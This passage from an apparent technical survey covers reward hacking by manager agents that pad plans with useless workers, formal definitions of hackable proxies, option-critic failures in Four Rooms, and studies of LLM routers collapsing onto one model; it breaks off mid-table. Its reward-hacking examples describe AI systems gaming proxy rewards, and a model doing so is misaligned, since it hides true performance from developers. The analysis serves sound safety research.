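However, changing which plan is best does not ensure that the manager finds the new best plan. The two-worker update from the previous section also applies to a choice between two plans. Suppose the manager starts with an even split between the plans, the learning rate is 0.1 and λ is 0.05. The padded plan has a reward advantage of 0.65, and its share reaches 99% after about 830 average updates. If the developers then remove the bonus, the honest plan has an advantage of only 0.2, so returning to an even split takes about 2,700 updates, as in the two-worker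 case.

Sampling makes recovery harder, as it does for a neglected worker. When the manager chooses an honest plan once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts include one. The manager may learn from the other groups to pad its plans with, say, 12 workers instead of 20, without rediscovering how to divide the task.

This argument comes from the simple model, not from an experiment. In a real system, honest and padded plans share parts, so a language-model manager might recover gradually by dropping one useless worker at a time. The argument is still a reason to start fading the bonus while honest plans are common, and to check how often they occur before removing the bonus completely. An entropy bonus could help keep honest plans in the sample. Zhang found no principled schedule for fading such rewards, and suggests basing one on measured signs of convergence instead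 of the number of training steps.

### Formal definitions of a hackable proxy

The padding example compares only two plans. Skalse and colleagues give a general definition. Let J₁ be a policy's expected true reward and J₂ its expected proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward is hackable if it ranks at least one pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. If there is no such pair, the two rewards are unhackable, and no increase in the proxy can lower the true reward.

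Their example of a cleaning robot also applies to a manager that earns one point for each finished subtask. The robot works in a house with three rooms and earns one point for each room it cleans. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, this proxy is safe as long as the robot follows a fixed list of rooms, because any two rooms are worth more than any single one. If the third room is worth 3, the proxy fails, because the robot earns two points for cleaning the first two rooms, which are worth 2.5 together, but only one for cleaning the third. The manager can likewise score higher by finishing two minor subtasks than by finishing the most important one.

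Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies that can choose at random, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The result still holds when the set is restricted to policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic. Finite sets of policies always allow other unhackable proxies, but a learning manager is not limited to a finite set because it adjusts its probabilities continuously.

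In the padding example, letting the manager choose randomly between plans makes the proxy hackable at λ = 0.01, even though the honest plan earns a higher proxy reward (0.83) than the padded one (0.80). Suppose a manager uses the honest plan 90% of the time and otherwise gives up immediately, earning nothing. Its success rate is 72% and its proxy reward is 0.747. Switching to the padded plan would raise the proxy reward to 0.80 but lower the success rate to 60%.

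This makes the definition very strict. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking. The definition includes policies that training may never reach, and it treats a tiny loss of true reward the same as a disastrous one. It also counts policies that are excellent by the true reward but poor by the proxy, which are less worrying because training on the proxy is unlikely to produce them.

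Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking in a way closer to how developers choose proxies. A proxy qualifies if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy, representing ordinary behaviour, produces. Hacking occurs when a policy trained on that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and calls it less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

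One example is a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars influence the flow of human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. Automated cars trained on speed alone learned to block the on-ramps, which let the motorway flow freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380.

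Whether a plan counts as hacking depends on the base policy. Suppose a base manager never pads and splits its runs equally between a one-worker plan that succeeds 50% of the time and the three-worker plan that succeeds 80% of the time. On these runs, more workers go with more success, so the number of workers is a good proxy. The base manager succeeds 65% of the time, so moving to the padded plan, which succeeds 60% of the time, counts as hacking. If the base manager instead used the one-worker plan 80% of the time, it would succeed only 56% of the time. Moving to the same padded plan would then count as an improvement, even though the honest three-worker plan succeeds 80% of the time.

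Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a bound on how far optimisation can go safely:

(gain in true reward)/σ ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in proxy)/σ̃ − √((1 − r²) × D)].

The gains are relative to the base policy, r is the correlation, and σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under that policy. D is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the new policy's states and actions have moved from those of the base policy. Suppose a manager makes one choice per task and switches entirely to a plan that the base manager used 1% of the time. D is then 99. With a correlation of 0.9, the bound guarantees an improvement in the true reward only if the proxy rises by more than about 4.3 standard deviations. If the base manager used the plan half of the time, a rise of 0.44 standard deviations is enough. The bound does not apply to a plan that the base manager never used.

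Designers can use this result in training by subtracting a penalty from the reward when a policy moves away from the base policy. In the traffic simulator, the best version of the penalty brought the true reward to −1,150, compared with −930 for training on the true reward itself. Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalising changes in the states a policy reaches works better than penalising changes in its choices at each step. In a simulation of insulin dosing, small changes in the doses led to very different glucose levels, and penalising changes in the choices alone did not improve on the base policy. Small changes in a manager's choices can similarly add up over a run.

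These experiments did not involve managers directing workers. For a manager, a base policy that rarely spawns workers is safe against padding, but a strong penalty for deviating from it would also preserve serial collapse.

### Exploited proxies and badly set prices

A manager can choose an undesirable plan without exploiting a proxy. Suppose a successful task earns a reward of 1, calling the checker raises the success rate from 70% to 75%, and each call carries a penalty of 0.06. Calling the checker then lowers the manager's total reward by 0.01, so a manager that skips it is responding correctly to its reward. If the developers would gladly have accepted a 0.02 drop in total reward for those five points of success, they set the penalty too high. The measurement behind the penalty is still accurate, and the manager has not misrepresented it.

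The definition by Skalse and colleagues covers both cases, because an objective with a penalty of the wrong size also ranks some policies in the wrong order. The two cases need different repairs. Setting the penalty for calling the checker to 0.02 makes the call worthwhile. But when a manager adds 17 harmless, useless workers to an honest plan, any positive bonus per worker still rewards the padding, because the count includes useless workers too. The developers need a better measurement or no bonus.

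Inspecting individual runs can show which problem is present. If the reward gives resource use the wrong weight, the recorded resource use and results are accurate, and the developers disagree only with the trade-off between them. In a padded run, the log lists workers that finished their jobs, but removing them would not change the answer.

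## Small-scale experiments with learned options

In a maze or a video game, researchers can change one term of a training rule, keep everything else the same, and see how a manager and its workers respond. Most such experiments study option-critic, a method that learns a manager and a set of options together. The standard test is Four Rooms, a grid divided into four rooms connected by doorways, in which an agent moves one square at a time toward a goal.

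### How option-critic works

Many earlier methods first looked for useful subgoals and then trained an option to reach each one. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) showed how to learn both the manager and the options from the task reward alone. The developer chooses only the number of options. Every option may start in any state, so the system has to learn only the manager's policy and, for each option, a policy and a termination function β, which gives the option's probability of stopping in each state.

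The method also learns two kinds of value estimate. Q(s,o) is the future reward to expect if option o runs from state s, and V(s) is the future reward to expect if the manager chooses again there. Training repeats these steps:

1. If no option is running, the manager picks one, usually the option with the highest Q and occasionally a random one.
2. The option's policy picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state s′.
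3. The value estimates move toward the reward plus the discounted value of s′, which is (1−β) × Q(s′,o) + β × V(s′).
4. The option's policy makes actions with high estimated values more probable.
5. The option's probability of stopping in s′ rises if choosing again looks better than continuing, and falls if it looks worse.
6. The option stops with probability β, and otherwise continues.

The fifth step follows from the gradient of the expected reward. With ϑ for the parameters of the termination function and α for the learning rate, the update is

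change in ϑ = −α × (∂β/∂ϑ) × [Q(s′,o) − V(s′)].

The bracketed term is the advantage of continuing the option over choosing again. If continuing is worth 0.70 and choosing again is worth 0.80, the advantage is −0.10, and the option becomes more likely to stop in that state. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) draws on the same rule for networks where a router activates only a few of many parts.

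Bacon and colleagues tested option-critic in Four Rooms and moved the goal after 1,000 episodes. Over 350 runs, option-critic learned the original task about as quickly as two methods without options, and on average it recovered faster after the goal moved. Its options tended to stop near doorways, although nobody had marked doorways as subgoals. With eight options, it also beat DQN, a standard method without options, on three of four Atari games.

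### Options that stop at once or never stop

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Johnson and Weitzenfeld, 2025) describes two ways options degenerate. They can shrink until each lasts a single step, so that the manager in effect chooses every action. Or one option can grow to cover the whole task, which leaves the manager nothing to decide.

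An option that grows until it never stops is a form of collapse onto one worker. Options that shrink to a single step are harder to detect with the usual measures of collapse, because the manager may still spread its choices evenly among them. In the research assistant, growing would mean that the searcher never hands back control, and shrinking would mean that the manager reconsiders after every click the searcher makes.

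Bacon and colleagues noticed options shrinking in their Atari experiments and expected it, since primitive actions are enough to earn the full reward. The update also explains the shrinking. If V is the value of the best option, the advantage of continuing can never be positive, so training can only raise the probability of stopping, as Liu and Jing point out. If V instead averages over the choices of a manager that sometimes explores, it is slightly below the best value, and training makes the best option slightly more likely to continue. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *The Termination Critic*, add that noise in the value estimates can be enough to make an option stop. Two equally good options rarely have exactly equal estimates, so the running option often looks slightly worse.

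In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) found in tests on four Atari games that, without a countermeasure, the probability of terminating an option quickly rose to 100%.

### A cost for switching

The usual countermeasure, the deliberation cost, adds a constant η to the advantage of continuing:

change in ϑ = −α × (∂β/∂ϑ) × [Q(s′,o) − V(s′) + η].

Training now pushes an option to stop only if it is worse than a fresh choice by more than η. If η is 0.02 and a fresh choice is worth 0.80, an option worth 0.79 has a bracket of +0.01 and runs longer, while one worth 0.70 has a bracket of −0.08 and still learns to stop. If η is larger than all the differences in value, every option learns to continue everywhere, which is the opposite failure. A suitable η therefore depends on the scale of the rewards.

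Sources disagree about who introduced this term. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) credits Harb and colleagues, whose paper appeared at a conference in 2018. But Bacon and colleagues had already added a margin of 0.01 to the advantage in their Atari experiments, and they acknowledged a similar term in 2014 work by Mann, Mankowitz and Mannor. In some experiments they also subtracted a penalty from the reward at each switch. Harb and colleagues named the term and justified it by treating each choice of option as a computation that carries a penalty, from which they derived the margin. The fixed margin is the special case that counts only the next switch. In the full version, the value estimates also include the penalties for all later switches.

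Harb and colleagues reported these final scores for the version that counts only the next switch:

| η | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

In Amidar, which resembles a maze, options with a cost ran for long stretches and stopped at intersections. The scores include no measure of variation, so small differences between neighbouring settings may be chance. The improvement on Hero is more convincing, because eight of the nine settings with a cost, across both versions, scored above 13,000. The ninth, in the full version, scored zero. DQN had already scored 19,950 on Hero without options, so the cost may have repaired a fault in option-critic without giving it an advantage over simpler methods.

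Johnson and Weitzenfeld varied the same margin for a simulated mobile robot in a four-room maze, with five runs per setting and a limit of about 500,000 steps. These are some of their averages:

| Margin | Option length (steps) | Steps to converge | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 91,826 | 31.4 |
| 0.01 | 5.0 | 112,610 | 32.0 |
| 0.05 | 8.7 | 239,665 | 33.8 |
| 0.08 | 45.3 | 500,579 | 50.4 |
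| 0.10 | 33.4 | 500,336 | 41.8 |

Both kinds of degeneration appeared, but only long options hurt performance. At a margin of 0.08, options lasted about 45 steps on average, nearly the whole path, and training hit the limit. With no margin, options lasted barely more than one step, and the system learned faster than at any other setting.

Another experiment in the study seems to contradict this. When every option was forced to stop after one step, training took 172,864 steps, compared with 118,490 for learned termination. But these options should behave almost the same as options that nearly always stop on their own, which needed only 91,826. The default option-critic system also varied widely in this maze, averaging from about 113,000 to 175,000 steps across the study's four experiments. That variation could explain the apparent benefit of one-step options, but not the slowdown at large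 margins.

### A termination rule that ignores the reward

Harutyunyan and colleagues removed the task reward from the termination rule altogether. The option's policy still learns from the reward, but its termination function minimises

H(X|o),

the entropy of the state X in which option o stops, taken over all the states in which it starts. An option that stops equally often at two doorways has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that always stops at the same doorway has an entropy of zero. A slightly better alternative no longer gives an option a reason to stop, and developers have no margin to tune.

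They compared this rule with the deliberation cost in a version of Four Rooms where the goal moved every 20 episodes. Over a range of costs, options with a deliberation cost tended to either always stop or never stop. With the new rule, options usually stopped in small, distinct regions, and the system learned faster throughout training.

The rule does not ensure that an option stops somewhere useful, because always stopping in the same place gives zero entropy wherever that place is. In a small example, training favoured the state that the option visited most. The rule also does not make options differ, so two of them could learn to stop at the same doorway. Harutyunyan and colleagues suggest maximising the mutual information between the option and its stopping state instead, and *Learning Diverse Options via InfoMax Termination Critic* (2020) develops a similar objective. An option could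 also satisfy the formula by never stopping. Harutyunyan and colleagues did not see this happen in training, but they had no general way to rule it out.

### Policy necrosis

These remedies change when an option stops. Liu and Jing (September 2026) argue that option-critic's original Four Rooms test had a different problem: most of what the options had learned to do was wrong, and they had stopped learning. An option is necrotic in a state if its policy has committed there to an action that no optimal policy would take.

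Liu and Jing trace the problem to the temperature of the softmax that turns an option's preferences into probabilities. The preferences are divided by this temperature, which is separate from the weight of an entropy bonus. The original temperature was 0.001 and the learning rate was 0.25, so an estimated advantage is multiplied by 250 before it enters the softmax. If four actions start out equally likely, an advantage of 0.008 raises one of them from 25% to 71% in a single update, and an advantage of 0.032 raises it to about 99.9%. Early value estimates contain little information, so which action is favored is close to arbitrary. The option then rarely tries the others, and its updates shrink towards zero, as they do for a manager that nearly always calls the same worker.

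Liu and Jing used five versions of a grid with 103 squares besides the goal, each with a different kind of random movement. They did 350 training runs of 1,000 episodes for each setting. For the main comparisons, they froze the trained system, switched off random actions inside the options, and calculated the exact expected number of steps to the goal, with a cap of 1,000. The manager still made 10% of its choices at random. They then varied the termination rule, the amount of exploration inside options, and the number of options.

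#### The termination rule

To test termination, they forced every option to stop after each step. With a penalty of one point per step, systems with one, two, four and eight options needed about 963, 822, 384 and 122 steps, compared with 962, 821, 377 and 117 under learned termination. Adding options helped about as much when no option lasted longer than one step.

When the only reward was at the goal, the effect of learned termination, measured during training, depended on the number of options. It was 12% to 24% faster with two options, roughly equal with four, and 11% to 37% slower with eight. In tests with neural networks, the effect had no consistent direction.

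Liu and Jing also prove that a termination rule trained only on reward is not guaranteed to help in general. If the manager and the rule use the same values, no running option can look better than the manager's best choice, so a rule that treats ties as a reason to stop will end the option at every step.

The rule can do harm if the manager gives little-tried options a bonus and the rule does not. In an example from Liu and Jing, a good option gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4, and a bad option always gives 1/2. If the good option gives no reward on its first two tries, which happens with probability 1/16, the rule keeps the bad option running forever. Averaged over all runs, the loss is therefore at least 1/16 × 1/4 = 1/64 per step after the first two, while the total loss from stopping at every step grows only logarithmically. This is a worst case, and Liu and Jing also give an example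 in which the rule prevents a loss of reward by blocking unnecessary exploration.

#### Exploration inside the options

The clearest evidence for necrosis comes from splitting training runs in two. Liu and Jing trained each system for 500 episodes, saved its complete state, and continued it in two ways. One copy trained as before, and the other took a random action 10% of the time. The copies were identical at the split, so the random actions caused any systematic difference between them. With a reward only at the goal, the expected numbers of steps after training were:

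| Options | No added exploration | 10% random actions | Runs that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 306.7 | 55.4 | 350 of 350 |
| 2 | 152.9 | 67.2 | 344 of 350 |
| 4 | 79.1 | 69.3 | 211 of 350 |
| 8 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 138 of 350 |

A single option trained with exploration did about as well as eight options trained without it. Neither copy took random actions inside its options during the final evaluation, so the gain came from what the options had learned.

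The result also held in two continuous versions of the maze, where neural networks replaced the tables. A single option with the basic softmax averaged 977 steps in one maze and 970 in the other. Random actions reduced these averages to 299 and 250, and an entropy bonus on the option's actions reduced them to 207 and 156. In one of these mazes the basic softmax had a temperature of 0.5, so the failure does not require the extreme temperature used originally.

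#### Extra options as backups

Liu and Jing then examined why extra options help when nobody repairs the exploration. In one version of the maze with random jumps and a penalty per step, the average option was necrotic in about 59% of states whether the system had one option or eight, but the options failed in partly different states. The table gives the share of states in each condition; the third column covers states where the manager picks a necrotic option even though another would work.

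| Options | All options necrotic | Manager picks the wrong option | Manager picks a working option | Expected steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% | 959.5 |
| 2 | 36.5% | 17.6% | 45.9% | 875.8 |
| 4 | 15.5% | 32.9% | 51.6% | 509.4 |
| 8 | 3.9% | 42.7% | 53.4% | 220.5 |

Liu and Jing call this redundant coverage. Extra options make it unlikely that all of them fail in the same state, though they do not improve one another. The share of states where the manager's preferred option works rises by only about 12 percentage points, yet the expected number of steps falls by more than three-quarters. This is likely because the manager still makes some random choices, which can get the agent out of a state only if at least one option works there.

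If the eight options had failed independently, all of them would have been necrotic in 1.5% of states instead of 3.9%. By this measure, the eight options were equivalent to 6.2 independent ones. Liu and Jing summarise their results as showing that a set of options is equivalent to about half as many independent ones. This fits only one of their six estimates, 4.1 for eight options with a reward only at the goal. The other five are between 71% and 96% of the actual number of options.

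Once exploration has fixed the options, adding more can worsen performance. With a penalty per step and exploration throughout training, the expected number of steps rose from 36.5 with one option to 85.0 with eight. Each option gets less practice, and the manager has more options to tell apart.

In the cost-per-step experiments, the test for necrosis counts an option as necrotic wherever its most probable action is wrong, even if the option is still learning and would later correct itself. This weakness matters most for systems that explore, where an option may choose a wrong action only because it has had too little practice. The evidence that options had stopped learning comes from the softmax calculation and the split runs.

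### Earlier gains from options

The necrosis result is a good reason to reinterpret option-critic's original success in Four Rooms. Bacon and colleagues ran option-critic and both methods without options at the same temperature, 0.001. One of those methods had a single policy and no backup when that policy committed to a bad action, so it may have done worse partly because of a fault that more exploration would have fixed. The other learned action values directly, so it did not have this fault, but it also explored very little at that temperature. Liu and Jing kept the goal in one place, so their experiments do not test whether options help a system recover after the goal moves.

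The Atari results are harder to reinterpret. Bacon and colleagues noticed that their option policies quickly became deterministic and added an entropy bonus to prevent it, as did Harb and colleagues. This may have reduced necrosis, but nobody can apply Liu and Jing's test directly because it requires knowing the optimal actions. Their proofs also cover only termination rules trained on reward alone, so it remains open whether a deliberation cost or the predictability objective can be shown to help.

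Johnson and Weitzenfeld found that option-critic converged in about 175,000 steps in the four-room maze, compared with 459,000 for PPO, a standard method without options. They used a softmax temperature of 1, so the extreme commitment of the original experiment is unlikely. But PPO did not explore enough to converge until they added random actions. It also used a network fifty times as large, though smaller networks made it even slower. A better control would be option-critic with a single option and the same network and exploration.

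Harutyunyan and colleagues built sets of four options by hand and used them to plan routes from a known map in Four Rooms. Planning was faster with options than with primitive actions alone, and options with more predictable stopping places generally helped more. Necrosis, a learning failure, cannot explain this gain because these options did not learn.

### Managers of language-model workers

These experiments are useful for identifying causes, but their workers start without skills, learn alongside the manager, and choose among at most 18 simple actions. A language-model worker already has many skills, and developers often freeze it while they train the manager, in which case more exploration by the worker would not fix its failures. Researchers therefore cannot use these experiments to predict how often a manager of language models will collapse, or whether a deliberation cost would make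 it delegate better.

Developers can still use the controls from these experiments. Suppose a research assistant improves when its manager can choose among eight coders instead of one. The coders may have specialised, or they may be similar programs that happen to fail on different questions. To find out, developers could first fix the single coder's known faults, give it the same computing budget as the team, and compare the two again. They could also measure how far the manager falls short of an oracle router, which always picks a coder that succeeds if there is one, and compare that gap with the share of questions on which all eight coders fail. A large gap suggests that a better manager could help, but if all eight often fail on the same questions, the system needs better coders.

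## Benchmark studies of routers between language models

Routers are the easiest managers of language models to study because they make one choice per query and their workers are frozen. Researchers run every model on every query and store the quality and cost of each answer. They can then test a router and compare it with an oracle router by looking up the stored results. RouterBench, the most widely used such collection, holds results for 11 models on tasks that include mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

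Stored results also remove one cause of collapse, because most of these routers learn from every model's answers and so don't lack results from neglected workers. Many still send nearly every query to one model. Researchers have offered four explanations: the router scores some models higher whatever the query, one label dominates the training data, the labels credit models that succeeded by luck, or one model really is the best choice for almost every query.

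### Paying for GPT-4 when a cheaper model would do

A typical router predicts how well each model will answer a query and what the answer will cost, then picks the model with the highest predicted quality within the user's budget for that query. With a generous budget, several such routers on RouterBench call GPT-4 for nearly every query, far more often than the oracle does. *When Routing Collapses* (Lai and Ye, 2026) found similar concentration on MMR-Bench, where the queries include images. Two routers called the strongest model almost every time, and two others sent more than 80% of the queries to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

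The difference from the oracle is so large because models often tie. On 94.9% of RouterBench queries, the best two models earn the same score. The oracle then picks the cheaper one, but a router's predicted scores are almost never exactly equal. If the router predicts 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.90 for a small model that would answer equally well, it calls GPT-4. The budget does not prevent this, because it only excludes models that cost too much, and the router gains nothing by spending less.

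On RouterBench, this concentration wastes money but barely reduces accuracy. The strongest model alone scores about 0.805, and no router in the later version of the study scores above 0.806 at any budget, so switching to another of these routers would improve quality by almost nothing. But users pay for GPT-4 on many queries that a cheaper model would have answered just as well.

Even a router that hasn't been trained can overpay. Lai and colleagues tested Jev 1.14, a proprietary decision model, by showing it results from similar queries and telling it to ignore cost. When it picked an acceptable model on RouterBench, it overpaid 97.7% of the time. On MixInstruct, where only 14.2% of queries have acceptable models at different prices, the figure was 5.7%. Jev was following its instructions, so the fault lay in an objective that left out cost.

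### Why the scores favour strong models

The two versions of the study by Lai and colleagues explain this behaviour differently. In the first, from February 2026, Lai and Ye called it "routing collapse" and attributed it to near-ties, where a small prediction error can change which model ranks first. When they added unbiased noise to the oracle's quality scores, its choices shifted towards the strongest model. But unbiased errors favour the cheaper of two equal models as often as the more expensive one. If five of the 11 models answer a query correctly, small random errors give each of the five about a fifth of the calls. Such errors can raise GPT-4's share above what it gets from the oracle, which always prefers a cheaper model in a tie, but they cannot bring it near 100%.

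In the revision, Lai and colleagues describe the problem as overpayment and strong-model over-selection, and they test what makes the errors favour strong models. They measured premium preference, the rate at which scores favour an expensive, capable model over a cheaper one. With symmetric noise, the rate on RouterBench was 50.0%. Shifting each model's score by a small fixed amount that reflected its overall ability on the training queries raised the rate to 79.3%. When they reassigned the same shifts to models at random, the rate averaged 48.7% over 200 repetitions. The pattern was the same on three other benchmarks, where the shifts that matched ability gave rates between 68.4% and 78.1%. A fixed advantage for capable models is therefore enough to produce the preference without any other bias in the symmetric noise.

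To find out whether real routers contain such an advantage, they split each score into two parts:

score of model m on query q = average score of m + query-specific part.

Suppose GPT-4's average score is 0.80 and a small model's is 0.65. If the query-specific parts change each score by at most 0.05, the router picks GPT-4 for every query, including those that both models would answer correctly. The table shows the premium preference that remains when a router uses only one part of its scores.

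| Type of router | Full scores | Averages only | Query-specific parts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts quality by regression | 97.6% | 98.6% | 46.0% |
| Copies results from similar queries | 78.8% | 94.8% | 47.7% |
| Ranks the models | 81.6% | 92.6% | 49.4% |
| Classifies queries by best model | 53.0% | 56.6% | 48.4% |

The routers' preference for strong models comes almost entirely from the models' average scores. Equalising the spread of their scores had little effect. The preference also persisted when Lai and colleagues tested routers on the queries they were trained on, and when they replaced predicted costs with true ones, so poor generalisation and wrong cost estimates are unlikely to be the main cause.

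A router that can learn little from the text of a query should rely on each model's average performance. This becomes a problem when several models are good enough, because the router then chooses by average performance when it should choose by price.

### EquiRouter

EquiRouter, the remedy that Lai and colleagues propose, learns to rank the models for each query as well as to predict their quality. It learns from pairs of models in the stored results. If one model answered better, its score should be higher; if both did equally well, the cheaper one should score higher. When model i should rank above model j, the training loss for the pair is

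log(1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))),

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the router's scores. The loss shrinks as model i's score rises above model j's. EquiRouter also has a component that combines features of the query with a learned description of each model, so that the same query can affect each model's score differently.

The main test measures the cost of matching the strongest model's quality with a router, as a share of the cost of calling that model every time.

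| Benchmark | Best rival | EquiRouter | EquiRouter without the price rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 97.5% | 89.1% | 89.3% |
| MMR-Bench | 99.0% | 87.8% | 88.8% |
| MixInstruct | 96.5% | 95.2% | 96.7% |
| RouterEval | 87.2% | 77.8% | 78.8% |

On RouterBench, EquiRouter matches GPT-4's performance at about 11% lower cost than calling GPT-4 every time, and at 8.6% lower cost than the best competing method. The first version of the study tested an earlier form of EquiRouter and reported a saving of about 17% over the best competing method.

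The price rule, which ranks the cheaper of two equally good models higher, contributes little on RouterBench. Removing it worsens the result by 0.2 percentage points, less than the standard deviation of about 0.6 points across five runs with different data splits. The router never reached GPT-4's quality without the pairwise ranking, or without the component that combines query and model features. Choosing the right model for each query may therefore explain more of the saving than a preference for low prices.

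EquiRouter's lead also depends on the amount of training data. The main results come from training on 40% of the queries. With 60%, two rivals were cheaper on RouterBench, and one was cheaper on RouterEval with both 60% and 80%. The RouterEval results are inconsistent, because two systems with peak scores of 0.7794 and 0.7795 count as missing the target quality, while two with lower peaks of 0.7788 and 0.7790 count as reaching it. MixInstruct and RouterEval lack reliable prices, so Lai and colleagues used model size as a substitute for cost.

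### Training data dominated by one label

Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, trained routers that collapsed onto the cheapest model instead of the strongest. They ran four models from the Gemma 4 family on 51,689 queries, and a judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points. The label for a query was the cheapest model whose answer earned 2 points. They trained the routers on 12,000 instructions from the Alpaca dataset, and 79.3% of the labels named the smallest model. (It is a coincidence that Lai and colleagues' noise test gave the same figure.)

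Two of the routers used surface features such as length and punctuation, and a third, based on the small language model DistilBERT, read the full text. All three predicted 79.3% to 79.4% of the labels correctly, as a router would by always choosing the smallest model. The DistilBERT router was the only one to correctly identify any queries that needed a larger model, and it found just 3.6% of those labelled for one of the three larger models.

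Garg and Sagtani then replaced the features with random numbers and, in a separate test, shuffled the labels. Accuracy was 79.3% both times, so they concluded that the label frequencies alone cause the collapse. These controls show that the original routers made almost no use of the query, but not whether the features contained useful information that training failed to use. A classifier without useful features should always predict the most common label, because that maximizes accuracy.

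A balanced loss, which gives rare labels more weight, is a better test. It lowered accuracy to 41.6%, but the router now chose every model at least sometimes. The router found 47.1% of the queries labelled for the smallest model, 13.3% and 9.3% for the two middle ones, and 54.8% for the largest. These recall rates average 31.1%, compared with 25% for random choice, so the router had little ability to tell which query needed which model.

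Label accuracy is also a poor measure of the harm, because it counts calling a small model that fails as no worse than calling a large model unnecessarily. Garg and Sagtani report a 7.9-point loss from collapse on Alpaca, comparing the router's 78.7% with an oracle's 86.6%. The router's figure appears to be label accuracy, whereas the oracle's is the share of queries answered fully correctly. The smallest model answers only 66.4% of the Alpaca queries fully correctly, so always calling it falls about 20 points short of the oracle.

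Garg and Sagtani argue that errors by the judge make the imbalance worse. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the judge gave the largest model full marks for 58.3% of its answers, although the model chose the correct option 82.1% of the time. Such errors can hide the benefit of calling the largest model, because a query that only this model answers correctly may look like one that no model can solve. However, the routers were trained only on Alpaca, so the experiment does not test whether errors on MMLU contribute to collapse. The imbalance also depends on the mix of tasks. Across all six benchmarks, the smallest model is the cheapest adequate choice for 60.7% of the queries that at least one model can solve. The trained router did much worse still on medical questions than on Alpaca.

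### Labels that credit lucky models

*Breaking the Tie* (Lu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) also uses the term "routing collapse", but for a loss of accuracy rather than concentration on one model. It focuses on queries that several models answer correctly. If the training data name only one of these models as the right choice, they may name a weak model that happened to succeed. The paper calls this routing noise.

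The proposed remedy first groups similar queries into clusters and counts how often each model succeeds in each cluster. For each training query, it then divides credit among only the models that succeeded, according to their record in that query's cluster. A small BERT model learns to predict these shares and sends each new query to the model with the largest predicted share.

With five models and seven benchmarks, the router averaged 79.8%, compared with 77.2% for the best single model and 90.0% for the oracle. Choosing the best model for each benchmark gave 78.8%, though this requires knowing which benchmark a query comes from. The router beat this method by only 1.0 point. HumanEval had 33 test problems, so solving two more of them would raise the average by almost 0.9 points.

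The evidence for shared credit looks stronger. When Lu and colleagues gave all the credit to the successful model with the best record in the cluster, the average fell to 71.3%. This comparison does not show that lucky answers caused the loss, because both kinds of label use the cluster records to filter out lucky models. To test that, researchers could give all the credit to one successful model, chosen either at random or by its cluster record, and compare the resulting routers.

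The published formula leaves some doubt about how evenly the models share credit. Each model's share is proportional to the exponential of its score in the cluster, which the paper defines as a count of successes. With raw counts, a model with 90 successes would get about 22,000 times as much credit as one with 80, or nearly all of it. The experiments may have used rescaled counts.

Lu and colleagues also tested a stronger set of five models and reported that the "vast majority" of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, went to Qwen3-Coder-30B. This is hard to reconcile with their accuracy figures, because that model alone solved 49% of the AIME problems but the router scored 82%. Their experiments therefore give little evidence about whether noisy labels make a router concentrate on one model.

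### A model that may deserve most of the calls

*RouterWorld* (Li, Emelin and colleagues, 2026) tested routers that aim for fast as well as correct answers. In one setting, the training data contain every model's result for each query. In the other, they contain only one randomly chosen model's result for each query, since a company with millions of users cannot run every model on every request.

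On single-turn queries with seven models, a small neural network with complete data was correct 52.0% of the time and chose the fastest correct model 38.2% of the time. With partial data, it was correct more often (83.6%) but chose the fastest correct model less often (14.6%). Always calling the largest model, Qwen3-235B, was correct 89.1% of the time and was the fastest correct choice 9.1% of the time. The Avenger router had the same results as the largest model.

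Li and colleagues attribute the shift to missing comparisons, because a router cannot learn that a faster model would also have succeeded if its training data omit that model's result. But the training goal also changed. Most routers trained on complete data learned to predict the fastest correct model, while most trained on partial data learned only from examples where the observed model was correct, with that model as the label regardless of its speed. If three models succeed on 90%, 60% and 30% of similar queries and appear equally often in the log, they account for 50%, 33% and 17% of these labels. A router that learns this pattern picks the most accurate model. The log also records each observed model's speed, so developers could penalise slow answers even without complete data.

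Li and colleagues also trained routers over five rounds on data from the routers' own earlier choices. Two standard routers barely improved, but BaRP, which uses a policy gradient and keeps exploring, raised its combined score for accuracy and speed from 0.294 to 0.320. This agrees with the theoretical point that more data of the same kind cannot replace missing comparisons.

The collapse was clearest on tasks with many steps, such as finding a product in an online shop. For each task, the router chooses one model, which carries out all the steps. Several routers that learned from partial data always chose the same model. Li and colleagues call this "rational given the reward structure", because the strongest model plans better and needs fewer steps. On simulated household tasks, Qwen3-235B takes a median of 18 steps, compared with 50 for GPT-OSS-20B.

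Their own results can be used to check this. The table compares routers trained on partial data with always calling one model. The scores for the two sets of models come from different tests.

| Models available | Choice rule | Tasks solved | Fastest successful model chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Always Qwen3-235B | 68.0% | 38.9% |
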